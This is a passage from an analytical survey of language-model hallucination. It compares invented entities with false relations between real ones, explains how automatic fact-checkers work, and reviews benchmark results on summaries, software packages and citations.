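- 55 (1.9%) came from the article but were in the wrong place. One summary put a power station in Swansea, which was only where a man in the story came from.

So just over half of the 862 additions were true. Maynez and colleagues had already argued for accepting such additions when they are factual and improve the summary, though they noted that researchers disagreed on this.

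The 421 bad additions are again an upper limit on the number of invented entities, because they include real places and people in the wrong role, as well as entities that the annotators could neither confirm nor rule out by searching. Even so, bad additions outnumbered misplaced names from the article by nearly eight to one. That ratio covers only entities, so it leaves out sentences with the right names and the wrong verb.

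An industrial study seems to show the opposite. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 500 outputs from Microsoft's production systems and from benchmark systems including ChatGPT, and found hallucinations in 34. New entities accounted for only 5% of the intrinsic hallucinations. With so few faulty outputs, that is probably one or two cases.

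The low figure also follows partly from the definition. Wang and colleagues count an error as intrinsic only if it contradicts the input, which excludes most new names because they are only unverifiable. For example, they classify it as an extrinsic entity error when a summary gives the name "Symeon" to a paralyzed man whom the source leaves unnamed. A new name can count as intrinsic only if the source rules it out, for instance by giving the man a different name.

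The 5% supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a detector looking only for new entities will miss most contradictions of the source, but it doesn't show that models rarely invent things. On their internal benchmark of 1,400 summaries, which was not limited to intrinsic errors, a check for unsupported entities caught 39.7% of the hallucinated summaries. Some of those catches may have been due to chance, because only about half of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated.

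### Counts for newer models

FRANK has no close equivalent for the language models of 2025 and 2026, and the available evidence is either coarse or narrow. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, had people label errors in summaries from eight systems across news, reports, medical papers and three kinds of dialogue. For faithfulness in English, GPT-4o scored 86.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.4%, against 77.6% for BART. The mix of error types did not differ significantly between proprietary and open language models, or between English and Chinese. (All of these models have since been superseded.)

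Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, found many out-of-context and entity errors, and few coreference errors, in summaries by ten models ranging from BART to GPT-4 Turbo. The top two types match FRANK's on XSum. But the labels came from another language model, Llama 3 70B, and its verdicts on whether a sentence was wrong at all had a balanced accuracy of only 77% on human-labelled test data. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on right and wrong sentences, so guessing gives 50%.)

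*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* counted hallucinations in the models' summaries of reports on the mechanical removal of blood clots from brain arteries. The wrong side of the body made up 44.7% of the hallucinations, and the wrong reopened vessel another 30.7%. These are nearly all relation fabrications, but the models had little opportunity to invent an entity, because a side can only be left or right and vessels come from a fixed anatomical list. When one model described an artery segment that the report never mentioned, the segment was a real one.

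*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations at a Japanese hospital. Twelve were contextual, six were fabrications, one was a false causal claim and none was a wrong negation. Five of the six fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment, compared with five of the twelve contextual errors. Fabrications may be more severe, but the numbers are too small to establish this. A "fabrication" in a patient's record could also be either something that doesn't exist or an ordinary finding that nobody had made.

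Errors of this kind may also be rare. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by language models.

The examples in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also involve real names. A summary by a GPT model said that Claude had the smallest gap from human summaries, but the paper being summarized had found that GPT's was the smallest. A summary by the Kimi model singled out GPT and Claude as having nearly identical profiles, but the paper had named no such pair. The recent evidence suggests that newer summarizers mostly misstate relations between real things, but none of these studies counted non-existent entities separately.

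### How checkers compare a summary with its source

Researchers have built several families of automatic checkers, and a small example shows how they differ. Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, use an article that begins "Marcy Smith was woken up by her son David" and goes on to describe a house fire. They illustrate one type of error with "Maggie Smith", who isn't in the article. Three short sentences adapted from their example will serve as a test:

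- "David woke Marcy Smith" is true.
- "Maggie woke Marcy Smith" contains a new name.
- "Marcy Smith woke David" swaps two names from the article.

**Word and entity overlap.** The simplest checkers test whether the summary's words or names also appear in the source. An entity check flags "Maggie" because that name isn't in the source, but it misses the swapped sentence, which contains the same names as the true one.

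Taking word order into account doesn't necessarily help. ROUGE-L, a standard overlap score, counts words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. The swapped sentence shares "Marcy", "Smith" and "David" in that order with the article's opening, while the true sentence shares only "Marcy" and "Smith", so the false sentence scores higher on this comparison.

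Overlap checks also flag true information that the article doesn't contain. In a test by Cao and colleagues, an overlap check was 92.9% accurate at detecting whether the article supported an entity, but treating every unsupported entity as false was only 81.3% accurate. They had removed misplaced names from the data beforehand, so the test did not cover swaps. Researchers still use the method. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts an entity as hallucinated if it appears in neither the source nor a reference summary, so it does not flag additions that also appear in the reference.

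A second approach extracts triples from both texts and looks for matches. In Pagnoni and colleagues' baseline version, a language model turns each part of a triple into a vector, and two triples match if all three pairs of corresponding parts have a cosine similarity above 0.6. This should catch the new name, unless the vectors for "Maggie" and "David" are similar enough to match.

The article's passive wording interferes with a method that compares subjects with subjects, which should otherwise catch swapped names easily. The article gives the triple (Marcy Smith, was woken up by, David). The swapped sentence gives (Marcy Smith, woke, David), which has the same subject and object and a relation that may be close enough to pass. The true sentence gives (David, woke, Marcy Smith), which doesn't match. The checker could therefore accept the false sentence and reject the true one. Rewording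 is probably one reason this baseline's scores correlated at 0.16 with human judgments on CNN/DM and not at all on XSum.

A parser can break a sentence into dependency arcs, each linking two words by a grammatical relation, such as "woke" to its subject. The checker DAE uses a trained classifier to judge whether the source supports each arc. For "Maggie woke Marcy Smith", the subject arc fails and the object arc passes. For "Marcy Smith woke David", both arcs should fail, so this method can in principle detect and locate both errors.

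DAE is less good at telling a wrong name from a wrong verb. In "David scolded Marcy Smith", the subject and object arcs both fail because both attach to the wrong verb. Zhu and colleagues adapted DAE to name error types, treating failed subject and object arcs as entity errors and only failed auxiliary verbs as predicate errors. Under those rules, the wrong verb "scolded" would count as an entity error.

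The version of DAE in the FRANK comparison had been trained on at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of article and summary combined, so it processed only part of many CNN/DM articles. It could therefore also treat the name of a real person mentioned further down as new.

Entailment models classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. FactCC, an early checker of this kind, was trained on CNN/DM sentences with four types of artificial mistake added. An ideal entailment model would reject both of the false test sentences, but a weak one that relies on shared vocabulary will tend to accept the one with swapped names. Most such checkers return one score for a whole sentence, which doesn't show whether the error is in a name or a relation.

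Question-answering checkers generate questions from the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the article, and compare the answers. When the summary replaces David with the new name Maggie, the checker answers "Who woke Marcy Smith?" with "Maggie" from the summary and "David" from the article, and the mismatch exposes the error. But "Whom did Maggie wake?" may not expose it, since a model that ignores the unfamiliar name will answer "Marcy Smith" from either text.

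The swapped names are harder to catch. The article doesn't answer "Who woke David?", but a weak model will pick the only other name in the sentence, Marcy Smith, which matches the summary. A mismatch also doesn't reveal the type of error, since wrong nouns and wrong verbs can both lead to a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues left question-answering checkers out of their comparison for this reason.

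**Probability scores.** Some checkers use a language model's probabilities instead. BARTScore measures how probable a summary is, given the article. Cao and colleagues do something similar for single entities. For an entity e in context c, with source document S, they compare two probabilities:

p_prior = P(e | c) and p_posterior = P(e | c, S)

If a name is hardly more probable with the source than without it, the source probably gives no reason to use it. A classifier that combined these two probabilities with an overlap check judged whether entities were true with 91.0% accuracy, about ten points better than overlap alone. It did worse on the harder task of sorting entities into supported, added but true, and added and false, where it found only 56% of the false additions.

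### Which errors the checkers catch

Pagnoni and colleagues tested many of these checkers on FRANK by correlating their scores with human judgments. A checker could do well on a simple correlation just by telling poor systems from good ones, so the researchers removed each system's and dataset's average effect from both sets of scores and correlated what was left. The resulting correlations were low, at 0.20 for FactCC, 0.16 for DAE, 0.13 for ROUGE-L, and 0.06 and 0.00 for the two question-answering checkers.

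The averages combine datasets with different results. FactCC fell from 0.36 on CNN/DM to 0.07 on XSum, and DAE from 0.25 to 0.04, whereas ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.16. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the entailment checkers perform poorly on XSum's many out-of-article errors.

They then removed one family of errors at a time and recalculated the correlations. If a checker's correlation drops when a family is removed, the checker was good at catching that family. ROUGE-L did best on content verifiability errors (out-of-article and grammatical errors) and had a negative correlation with "semantic frame" errors (predicate, entity and circumstance errors). FactCC did best on frame errors, and the triple baseline and QAGS, one of the question-answering checkers, also did relatively well.

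As in the worked example, overlap detects added material and misses misused material. But the analysis can't compare invented entities with false relations because of how it groups errors. The frame error category combines wrong names and wrong verbs, nearly all of which are relation fabrications. The content verifiability category combines invented things, unverifiable claims about real things, and bad grammar.

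BUMP's pairs of summaries and altered copies allow a closer comparison. Ma and colleagues report how often each checker gave the altered copy the lower score, which would happen half the time by chance. These are the results for one checker from each family they tested:

| Checker | New entity | Misplaced entity | New predicate | Misused predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 (word overlap) | 86.1% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 51.7% |
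| DAE (dependency arcs) | 93.9% | 88.3% | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| FactCC (sentence entailment) | 59.1% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 90.4% | 91.4% | 86.8% | 79.3% |
| BARTScore (probability) | 97.4% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 96.6% |

"New" here means absent from the article (extrinsic), and the other columns show intrinsic errors. Each column is based on 76 to 128 pairs, so gaps of less than about ten points could easily be chance. Word overlap clearly does better on new entities than on misplaced ones, by 20 points. The gap is small or absent for DAE, QAFactEval and BARTScore. New names therefore seem to be easier to detect mainly for methods that look for new words, rather than easier in general.

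A harder test compares summaries of different articles. Ma and colleagues measured performance on it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random faithful summary outscores a random unfaithful one. QAFactEval did almost equally well on new entities (78.4%) and misplaced ones (77.7%), but got only 66.7% for misused predicates. ROUGE-2 got 55.4% for new entities, barely better than guessing, although it had ranked 86.1% of the same pairs correctly. Its score drops when a name disappears from an otherwise identical summary, but the score of a single summary is a poor guide to whether that summary is right.

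Ma and colleagues conclude that intrinsic errors are generally harder for checkers to detect. Their paired comparisons mostly support this, but DAE, FactCC and BARTScore did slightly better on the area measure for intrinsic errors than for extrinsic ones when annotators had been told which type of error to write.

Two altered summaries of the same article suggest that plausibility, as well as novelty, affects whether checkers catch an invented entity. Each summary included a detail that was not in the article. One replaced a woman's name with "Tim Horton", and 11 of the 12 checkers scored it lower than the original summary. The other replaced a record player with a black-and-white television, which suits the couple's love of the 1960s, and only four checkers scored it lower. An invented entity that fits its context may therefore be much harder to catch than a random name, and a fluent model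 will tend to invent ones that fit.

AggreFact, by contrast, contains errors that summarizers made themselves. Tang and colleagues measured recall, the share of faulty summaries that a checker flagged, on summaries that each contained only one type of error. The table shows results for four of the nine checkers. SummaC-Conv is an entailment checker, and the last two rows are ChatGPT with different prompts.

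| Checker | CNN/DM: new noun phrase | CNN/DM: misused noun phrase | XSum: new noun phrase | XSum: misused noun phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 76.4% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| QAFactEval | 79.1% | 56.3% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| ChatGPT, direct answer | 63.2% | 56.3% | 74.2% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 61.8% | 54.1% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

On CNN/DM, all nine checkers caught more of the summaries with new noun phrases. On XSum, six of the eight with usable results caught *fewer* of them. (Tang and colleagues write that ChatGPT's recall was 20 to 30 points higher on CNN/DM, but for new noun phrases their own figures show the opposite with both of these prompts.)

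The reversal probably occurs because new material is a good sign of error on CNN/DM, where correct summaries mostly stick to the article, but a poor one on XSum, where correct summaries also add material. About half of BART's additions on XSum were true. Tang and colleagues also had to set lower thresholds on XSum because even accurate summaries there got low scores. Whether new names are easier to detect than misplaced ones therefore depends on the checker and on how much the summaries in a dataset normally add.

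Wrong predicates (verbs) are also not consistently easier or harder to detect than wrong noun phrases. Among extrinsic errors, all nine checkers had higher recall for noun phrases than for predicates on CNN/DM, while six of eight had higher recall for predicates on XSum. These figures don't measure false alarms, and a checker can raise its recall by flagging more summaries.

### How far this applies to current checkers

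The percentages are probably out of date. About 90% of the summaries in AggreFact's comparison of error types came from systems older than BART and its contemporaries, and newer systems' errors are harder to detect. QAFactEval's balanced accuracy on CNN/DM fell from 80.3% on summaries from the oldest group of systems to 61.6% on those from the newest. BUMP's errors also differ from real ones. A BART summarizer assigned lower probability to the altered summaries than to its own output, and the checkers did worse on them than on a comparable set of machine-made errors.

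Oh and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to check summaries using a larger model's verdicts and explanations. Its scores for whole summaries had a correlation of 0.63 with human scores, against 0.51 for QAFactEval and 0.34 for SummaC-Conv. Naming the type of error was much harder. The trained model identified 52.5% of entity errors, 40.5% of predicate errors and 28.5% of out-of-context errors. Guessing among the seven types would give 14.3%. Training helped a lot, but the model is still too weak at telling types apart to give reliable counts of invented entities or false relations.

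Researchers still use the old error types to build and test newer checkers. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) tests language models as critics on FRANK. *InFi-Check* (2026) plants errors of FRANK's types in correct claims, for instance by changing an actress's last stage role from *My Fair Lady* to *Bless This House*. Both titles are real, so training a checker on such "entity errors" exposes it to substituted names but to few or no invented ones. Results for each error type also still vary between models. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) used language models to judge dialogue summaries, and Qwen2.5-32B did little better than chance on most error types.

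Some of the older findings follow from how a method works and will hold for any model. An overlap check cannot detect swapped names, however well it recognizes names. Entailment and question-answering checks don't have this built-in limit, and a strong language model that reads the whole article should easily detect swapped names such as Marcy and David.

But no checker that relies only on the source can tell whether Maggie was invented. It can establish that the article doesn't mention her, but the same would be true of a real neighbour whom the reporter left out. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the document.

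## Checking generated claims against outside evidence

A search beyond the source document can help settle whether a name like Maggie's is invented, but invented entities and false relations need different searches. A checker has to find the true relation to expose a false one. A search for an invented entity has nothing to find, so the checker has to judge whether a failed search means the entity doesn't exist.

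### One document against a whole search

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Kraków. A checker, human or automatic, can proceed like this:

1. Find a reliable document about Marie Curie.
2. Look up her birthplace, which is Warsaw.
3. Note that a person has only one birthplace.
4. Conclude that the claim is false.

Now suppose the model writes that she discussed her results with a chemist named Théodore Vasquelin. The check is longer and less certain:

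1. Search for the name wherever a chemist of her time would probably appear.
2. Rule out other spellings and namesakes.
3. If nothing turns up, estimate how likely the search was to find a real chemist of that description.
4. Conclude, with only as much confidence as that estimate allows, that he never existed.

The second check has no equivalent of the Warsaw entry, because reference works don't list chemists who never existed. The philosopher Karl Popper described the general problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). Proving that something doesn't exist would require searching the whole world, while one example is enough to prove that it does.

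Probability makes the third step more exact. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and h the probability that the search finds it if it does. If the search never returns a false match, then after it fails

P(exists | not found) = π(1 − h) / (π(1 − h) + 1 − π)

If 80% of the names in a batch are real and a search finds 95% of the real ones, a failed search lowers the probability that a name is real from 80% to 17%. If the names are obscure and the search finds only half of the real ones, the probability falls to 67%, so the name is still probably real. A second search engine adds little if it covers the same pages.

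This difference doesn't exactly match the distinction between false relations and invented entities. The Kraków check worked because nobody has two birthplaces, but many relations have no such limit. If a model writes that Curie once visited Reykjavik, a record of her trip to Rio de Janeiro doesn't refute it, and the checker must again interpret a failed search. Conversely, one document can refute some claims about invented people. An account of Curie's 1895 wedding refutes the claim that she married Théodore Vasquelin that year, whether or not a man of that name existed. It is still hard to show that the name is invented.

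If a register lists everything of a given kind, h equals 1, so a failed lookup reduces the probability of existence to zero. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything missing from the records is taken not to exist.

An entity's absence from a register shows that it was invented only if the register would have included it. In the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly issued in 2019 by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no case with a party named Varghese since 2010, when the court's electronic filing system began, and the docket number belonged to a different case. Because the system covered 2019, the search was enough to show that the decision did not exist, but it could not have shown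 this for a decision dated 1985.

### Software packages

Software packages come close to the ideal case. Programmers install most public Python packages from an index called PyPI and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. A checker can collect the package names in a model's code and look each one up. (It has to allow for private packages, and for modules whose names differ from their packages: the Python module `cv2` comes from a package called `opencv-python`.)

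In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check on 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 language models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

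The figure is a minimum because a package that someone had already registered under an invented name would have counted as real, and attackers have a motive to register such names. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each one ten more times, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker who notices a recurring name can publish malware under it, and looking up the name will then succeed. The package now exists but isn't what the generated code implies. The error has therefore changed from an invented entity to a false claim about a real one, even though the generated text is the same.

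The lookup also passes any real package that a model recommends for a job the package cannot do. Catching that error requires reading the package's documentation or doing a test run.

### Citations

Several registers list scholarly works, though none is complete. Crossref, a large registry of DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), covers most recent journal articles, but many books, reports and older papers have no DOI. If a cited DOI leads nowhere, the DOI is wrong, but the paper may still exist.

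A reference also has several parts, and any of them can be wrong. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) checked all 176 citations in six literature reviews written by GPT-4o. Of these, 35 (19.9%) were to works that do not exist. Of the 141 citations to real works, 64 (45.4%) had errors, most often in the DOI. Invented works made up 6% of the citations on depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures.

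Counts like these depend on judging which entity, if any, the text refers to. A reference with a real title and three wrong authors could misdescribe a real paper or describe an invented one with a borrowed title, and the reference alone may not be enough to tell which.

Invented references also get past reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) identified about 300 papers that cite nonexistent works, all from the ACL family of language-processing conferences.

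Even a perfect register can show only whether the cited work exists. Whether the work supports the claim is a separate relation, (work, supports, claim), which can be false even when every detail of the reference is correct. Suppose a model writes that coffee prevents gout and cites a real article about coffee and sleep. The title, authors, year and DOI all match the register, so the citation passes the lookup. A checker would have to read the article to find that it contains nothing about gout.

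In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models plant errors in true texts. A subtler example is an altered passage about the song "There! I've Said It Again", which attributes a remark about the song's unusual modulation to a December 1946 issue of *Variety*. *Variety* is a real magazine that was in print in 1946, so only the archive can show whether it printed the remark.

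This failure appears to be common. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of models' answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Checking only that sources exist would miss these errors when the sources are real.

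### Error counts in FAVABench

Most of what models write about is not listed in any register. For FAVABench, a benchmark that Mishra and colleagues built from answers to open questions, annotators checked such text using a Wikipedia reference and the first page of Google results, taking about ten minutes per answer. To label a claim Unverifiable, they had to list the ten pages they had looked through.

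One answer listed cricket grounds in Afghanistan, and the annotators labelled two of them Invented: "Mis Ainak Cricket Ground" in Logar province and "Bost University Cricket Ground" in Helmand. Mes Aynak is a real archaeological site in Logar and Bost University is real and in Helmand, so either could have a cricket pitch that no English-language page mentions. The labels are probably right, but they rest on a short search, and failing to find something this obscure is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

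The models date from 2023, so the counts are history. The table gives each label's share of the errors in each model's answers.

| Label | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 42.7% | 48.6% | 55.7% |
| Relation | 4.7% | about 3% | 2.8% |
| Sentence | about 19% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| Invented | 14.2% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Subjective | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | 9.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

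The first three labels mostly cover relation fabrications. Together, errors with these labels outnumber Invented errors by about four to one for the smaller Llama model, five to one for ChatGPT and eight to one for the larger Llama model. The true ratios may be lower, since annotators may have labelled some made-up names as Entity errors rather than Invented ones.

Mishra and colleagues write that invented errors were more common in the Llama models, but their figures show this only for the smaller one. An appendix gives a second, quite different breakdown of the human annotations, with 3% Invented and 40.3% Unverifiable, and they don't explain the difference. The two breakdowns could cover different batches of answers, or annotators could have changed how they distinguished things that don't exist from things they couldn't find.

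### Detection scores in FAVABench

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could find each type of error. They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged sentences that really contain the error) and recall R (the share of sentences with the error that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Their own detector, FAVA, takes the answer and five retrieved Wikipedia passages as input. The table compares it with three prompted models on text from two generators.

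| Detector | ChatGPT text: Entity | Relation | Invented | Llama 2 70B text: Entity | Relation | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.5 | 28.6 | 11.8 | 24.7 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 28.1 | 19.2 | 5.4 | 33.7 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 38.6 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 15.4 |
| FAVA | 54.5 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 57.3 | 34.5 | 52.2 |

FAVA's scores for Invented errors, 16.7 and 52.2, are hard to reconcile with a fixed level of difficulty, and the higher one is probably a mistake. The appendix gives FAVA's precision on those errors as 39.6% and its recall as 30.6%, which makes F1 34.5. The 16.7 does agree with its precision and recall, 10.0% and 50.0%. (FAVA's Entity score on ChatGPT's text has a similar problem: the appendix figures imply 43.1, not 54.5.)

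With the corrected figure, FAVA scores 34.5 on both Invented and Relation errors in the Llama text, and higher on Entity errors in both texts. Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak results on Invented and Unverifiable errors to the need for an intensive search over many documents, whereas FAVA reads only five. This fits the argument about failed searches, since five documents can refute a birth date but are poor evidence that a cricket ground doesn't exist. The scores on Sentence errors fit less consistently. These errors contradict the evidence outright, so one good document should expose many of them, yet FAVA scored 66.7 on them in ChatGPT's text and only 27.7 in Llama's.

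Relation errors were too rare to give reliable scores. GPT-4 scored 16.6 on them in one generator's text and 60.0 in the other's. On ChatGPT's text, FAVA detected them with 20.0% precision and 33.3% recall. One correct detection would produce those figures if FAVA flagged five sentences and the whole text had only three with relation errors. Larger counts could give the same ratios, but scores this sensitive to a few sentences cannot rank the error types.

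Relation errors were also scarce in a later project. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had GPT-4 insert errors of FAVA's types into answers, then had people label the results in five languages. Of the 5,777 labelled spans, 145 were relation errors (10 of them in Arabic), compared with 1,287 entity errors and 1,217 labelled as invented.

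### Why "entity errors" can look easiest

The results in *Halluverse-M3*, from February 2026, seem to contradict the idea that invented entities are hard to check. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, report that models detect entity errors most easily, relation errors less easily and whole-sentence errors least easily. They tested 14 models on altered answers to questions and altered summaries of dialogues, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The order was the same for every model, language and task. These are some of the English accuracies:

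| Model | Entity: answers | Summaries | Relation: answers | Summaries | Sentence: answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 90.1% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 88.6% | 85.1% | 77.3% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 86.9% | 83.5% | 75.1% | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 86.2% | 82.8% | 74.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.8% | 82.2% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 63.6% | 56.3% |
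| Mistral 7B | 77.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 58.4% | 52.9% | 45.1% |

All of these models are now out of date, but the design of the task matters more. Each model received the correct text alongside the altered one and had to classify the alteration as one of three types of error. It didn't have to detect the error or look for evidence. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

Under these conditions, entity errors are easy to detect because of how they were made. Abdaljalil and colleagues define an entity error as a claim that keeps the original relation and details but changes at least one entity. Their instructions for making one were to replace a named entity with another plausible one. A model that compares the two texts therefore finds a different name in the same position and little else changed. Because of these instructions, most of the errors are substituted entities rather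 than invented ones.

The benchmark's relation errors are also an unusual mixture, because they include changes to dates and quantities, which FAVA would usually count as entity errors. A new claim about an invented thing, such as a non-existent musical that a novel supposedly inspired, would be a sentence error, because nothing in the original corresponds to it. Some invented entities may therefore be in the category with the lowest scores.

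GPT-4o also inserted the errors, which Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge may explain why it ranked first. In HalluVerse25, the earlier version of the dataset, they observed that GPT-4o often mislabelled sentence errors as entity errors. If it tends to choose the entity label in uncertain cases, that could slightly raise its entity accuracy.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, found a similar order in reviews of scientific papers. They had a language model plant errors in the reviews and asked other models to name the type of each error. Without extra training, the models did best on wrong entities and numbers, and much worse on exaggeration, errors of time and changes of meaning that depend on context. Lin and colleagues attribute this to explicit cues in the wording. A changed name or number is easier to notice than a slightly stronger claim. The best model's average F1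 across the nine types was only 0.33 on single sentences.

High scores on planted errors don't carry over reliably to other conditions. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested a detector trained on planted errors on German text. Its F1 for finding errors of any type was 89.5 against GPT-4's record of the errors it had planted, but 65.0 against human labels of the same text. When the detector also had to name the type of error, its F1 was 73.2 against GPT-4's record and 45.0 against the human labels. The researchers judged this too weak to estimate how often models make each type of error.

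Naturally occurring errors can also be rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Lin and colleagues found 20 genuine factual errors in a sample of 1,161 real reviews. A model they trained on planted errors caught all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate is per review, the model raised about 250 false alarms.

### Invented entities without a search

The November 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues comes closer to testing the two failures separately, and it uses newer models. Its benchmark, HaluCheck, has one set of texts about real entities, half of them with planted errors, and another of encyclopedia-style entries about things that don't exist. The planted errors include facts moved from one entity to another, altered numbers and invented details, but Qiu and colleagues don't report separate scores for these three.

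Models could answer that a text contained an error, that it didn't, or that they were uncertain. An "uncertain" answer earned half a point. From the recall and the rate of uncertainty that Qiu and colleagues report, one can work out how the models divided their answers on the invented entries. These are the results for English:

| Model | Invented entries: flagged | Uncertain | Accepted | Texts about real entities: accuracy |
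|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.4% | 6.6% | 0% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 58.0% | 0.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 53.8% |

The models almost never labeled an invented entry true, but they differed in whether they labeled it false or uncertain. Without a search, "uncertain" is a defensible answer, because an unfamiliar name may belong to something real but obscure. Qiu and colleagues interpret the stronger models' high uncertainty as a sign that they "know what they do not know".

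Their prompt weakens that reading. Its one example of when to answer "uncertain" was a sentence about a regional novelist named Marcus Halloway and his "Greater Yorkshire Literary Prize". That sentence is much like an invented entry, so a model that followed the example closely would answer "uncertain" to most of the set. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 mini was given the same example and flagged 93.4% of the entries, but the stronger models may have followed it more faithfully.

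High rates of flagging are also hard to interpret. The set contains no true entries, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Qwen3 8B flagged nearly all the invented entries but was barely better than chance on texts about real entities, which suggests it flags too much in general. A fairer test would mix the invented entries with entries about real but equally obscure things.

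For real entities, the detectors could sometimes also supply the right fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 86.0% of the English errors it located, and GPT-5.4 corrected 63.8%. Models were prompted to leave the correction blank for anything that seemed not to exist. Web search results improved the average performance of five Qwen3 models at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and made "uncertain" answers less frequent.

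### What a current detector misses

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) returns to errors that models made on their own. It combines six human-annotated datasets, including part of FAVABench, into 6,461 examples covering answers, biographies, summaries, translations and descriptions of structured data. Each example comes with evidence to check it against, which GPT-5 retrieved where the original dataset had none.

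GPT-5 mini, prompted to reason before answering, marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that annotators had labelled as hallucinated, or 74.9%. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 missed spans by cause:

- 64% were labelling errors, where the evidence supported the text after all, or the span was a fragment or duplicate.
- 14% were overgeneralizations, which stretch a claim beyond what the evidence supports.
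- 11% were unsupported details.
- 7% were misattributions, such as a fact about one entity applied to another, or a detail credited to a passage that doesn't contain it.
- 3% were subjective language.

If the sorting is right, about 1,600 of the 10,066 human labels are wrong, and scores on these datasets understate how good the detector is. But no expert checked the sorting, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same family as the detector, so it may tend to agree with the detector rather than the annotators.

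Of the nine test sets, GPT-5 mini scored lowest on FAVABench, with an F1 of 0.26 for marking the right words. FAVA scored 0.24 on the same benchmark, which its developers had made. Noisy labels and the difficulty of finding evidence for open questions may each explain some of these low scores, since a retrieved page can easily leave out the relevant fact.

The 7% doesn't show that misattributions are easy to detect. Excluding labelling errors, they make up about a fifth of the misses, and unsupported details about three tenths. "Unsupported details" also covers far more than invented things, such as a restaurant that a model called "casual" because the field for its atmosphere was empty. Comparing how easily the detector finds the two types would require knowing how many of each are among the 7,542 spans it caught, but Huang and Lane sorted only the spans it missed.

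## Why models invent names and why they link real ones wrongly

When a model lacks a fact, it can decline to answer, name something real but wrong, or make something up. An explanation of either failure therefore has to cover why the model answered at all and why it gave a real name or an invented one. Most proposed causes cover only one of these.

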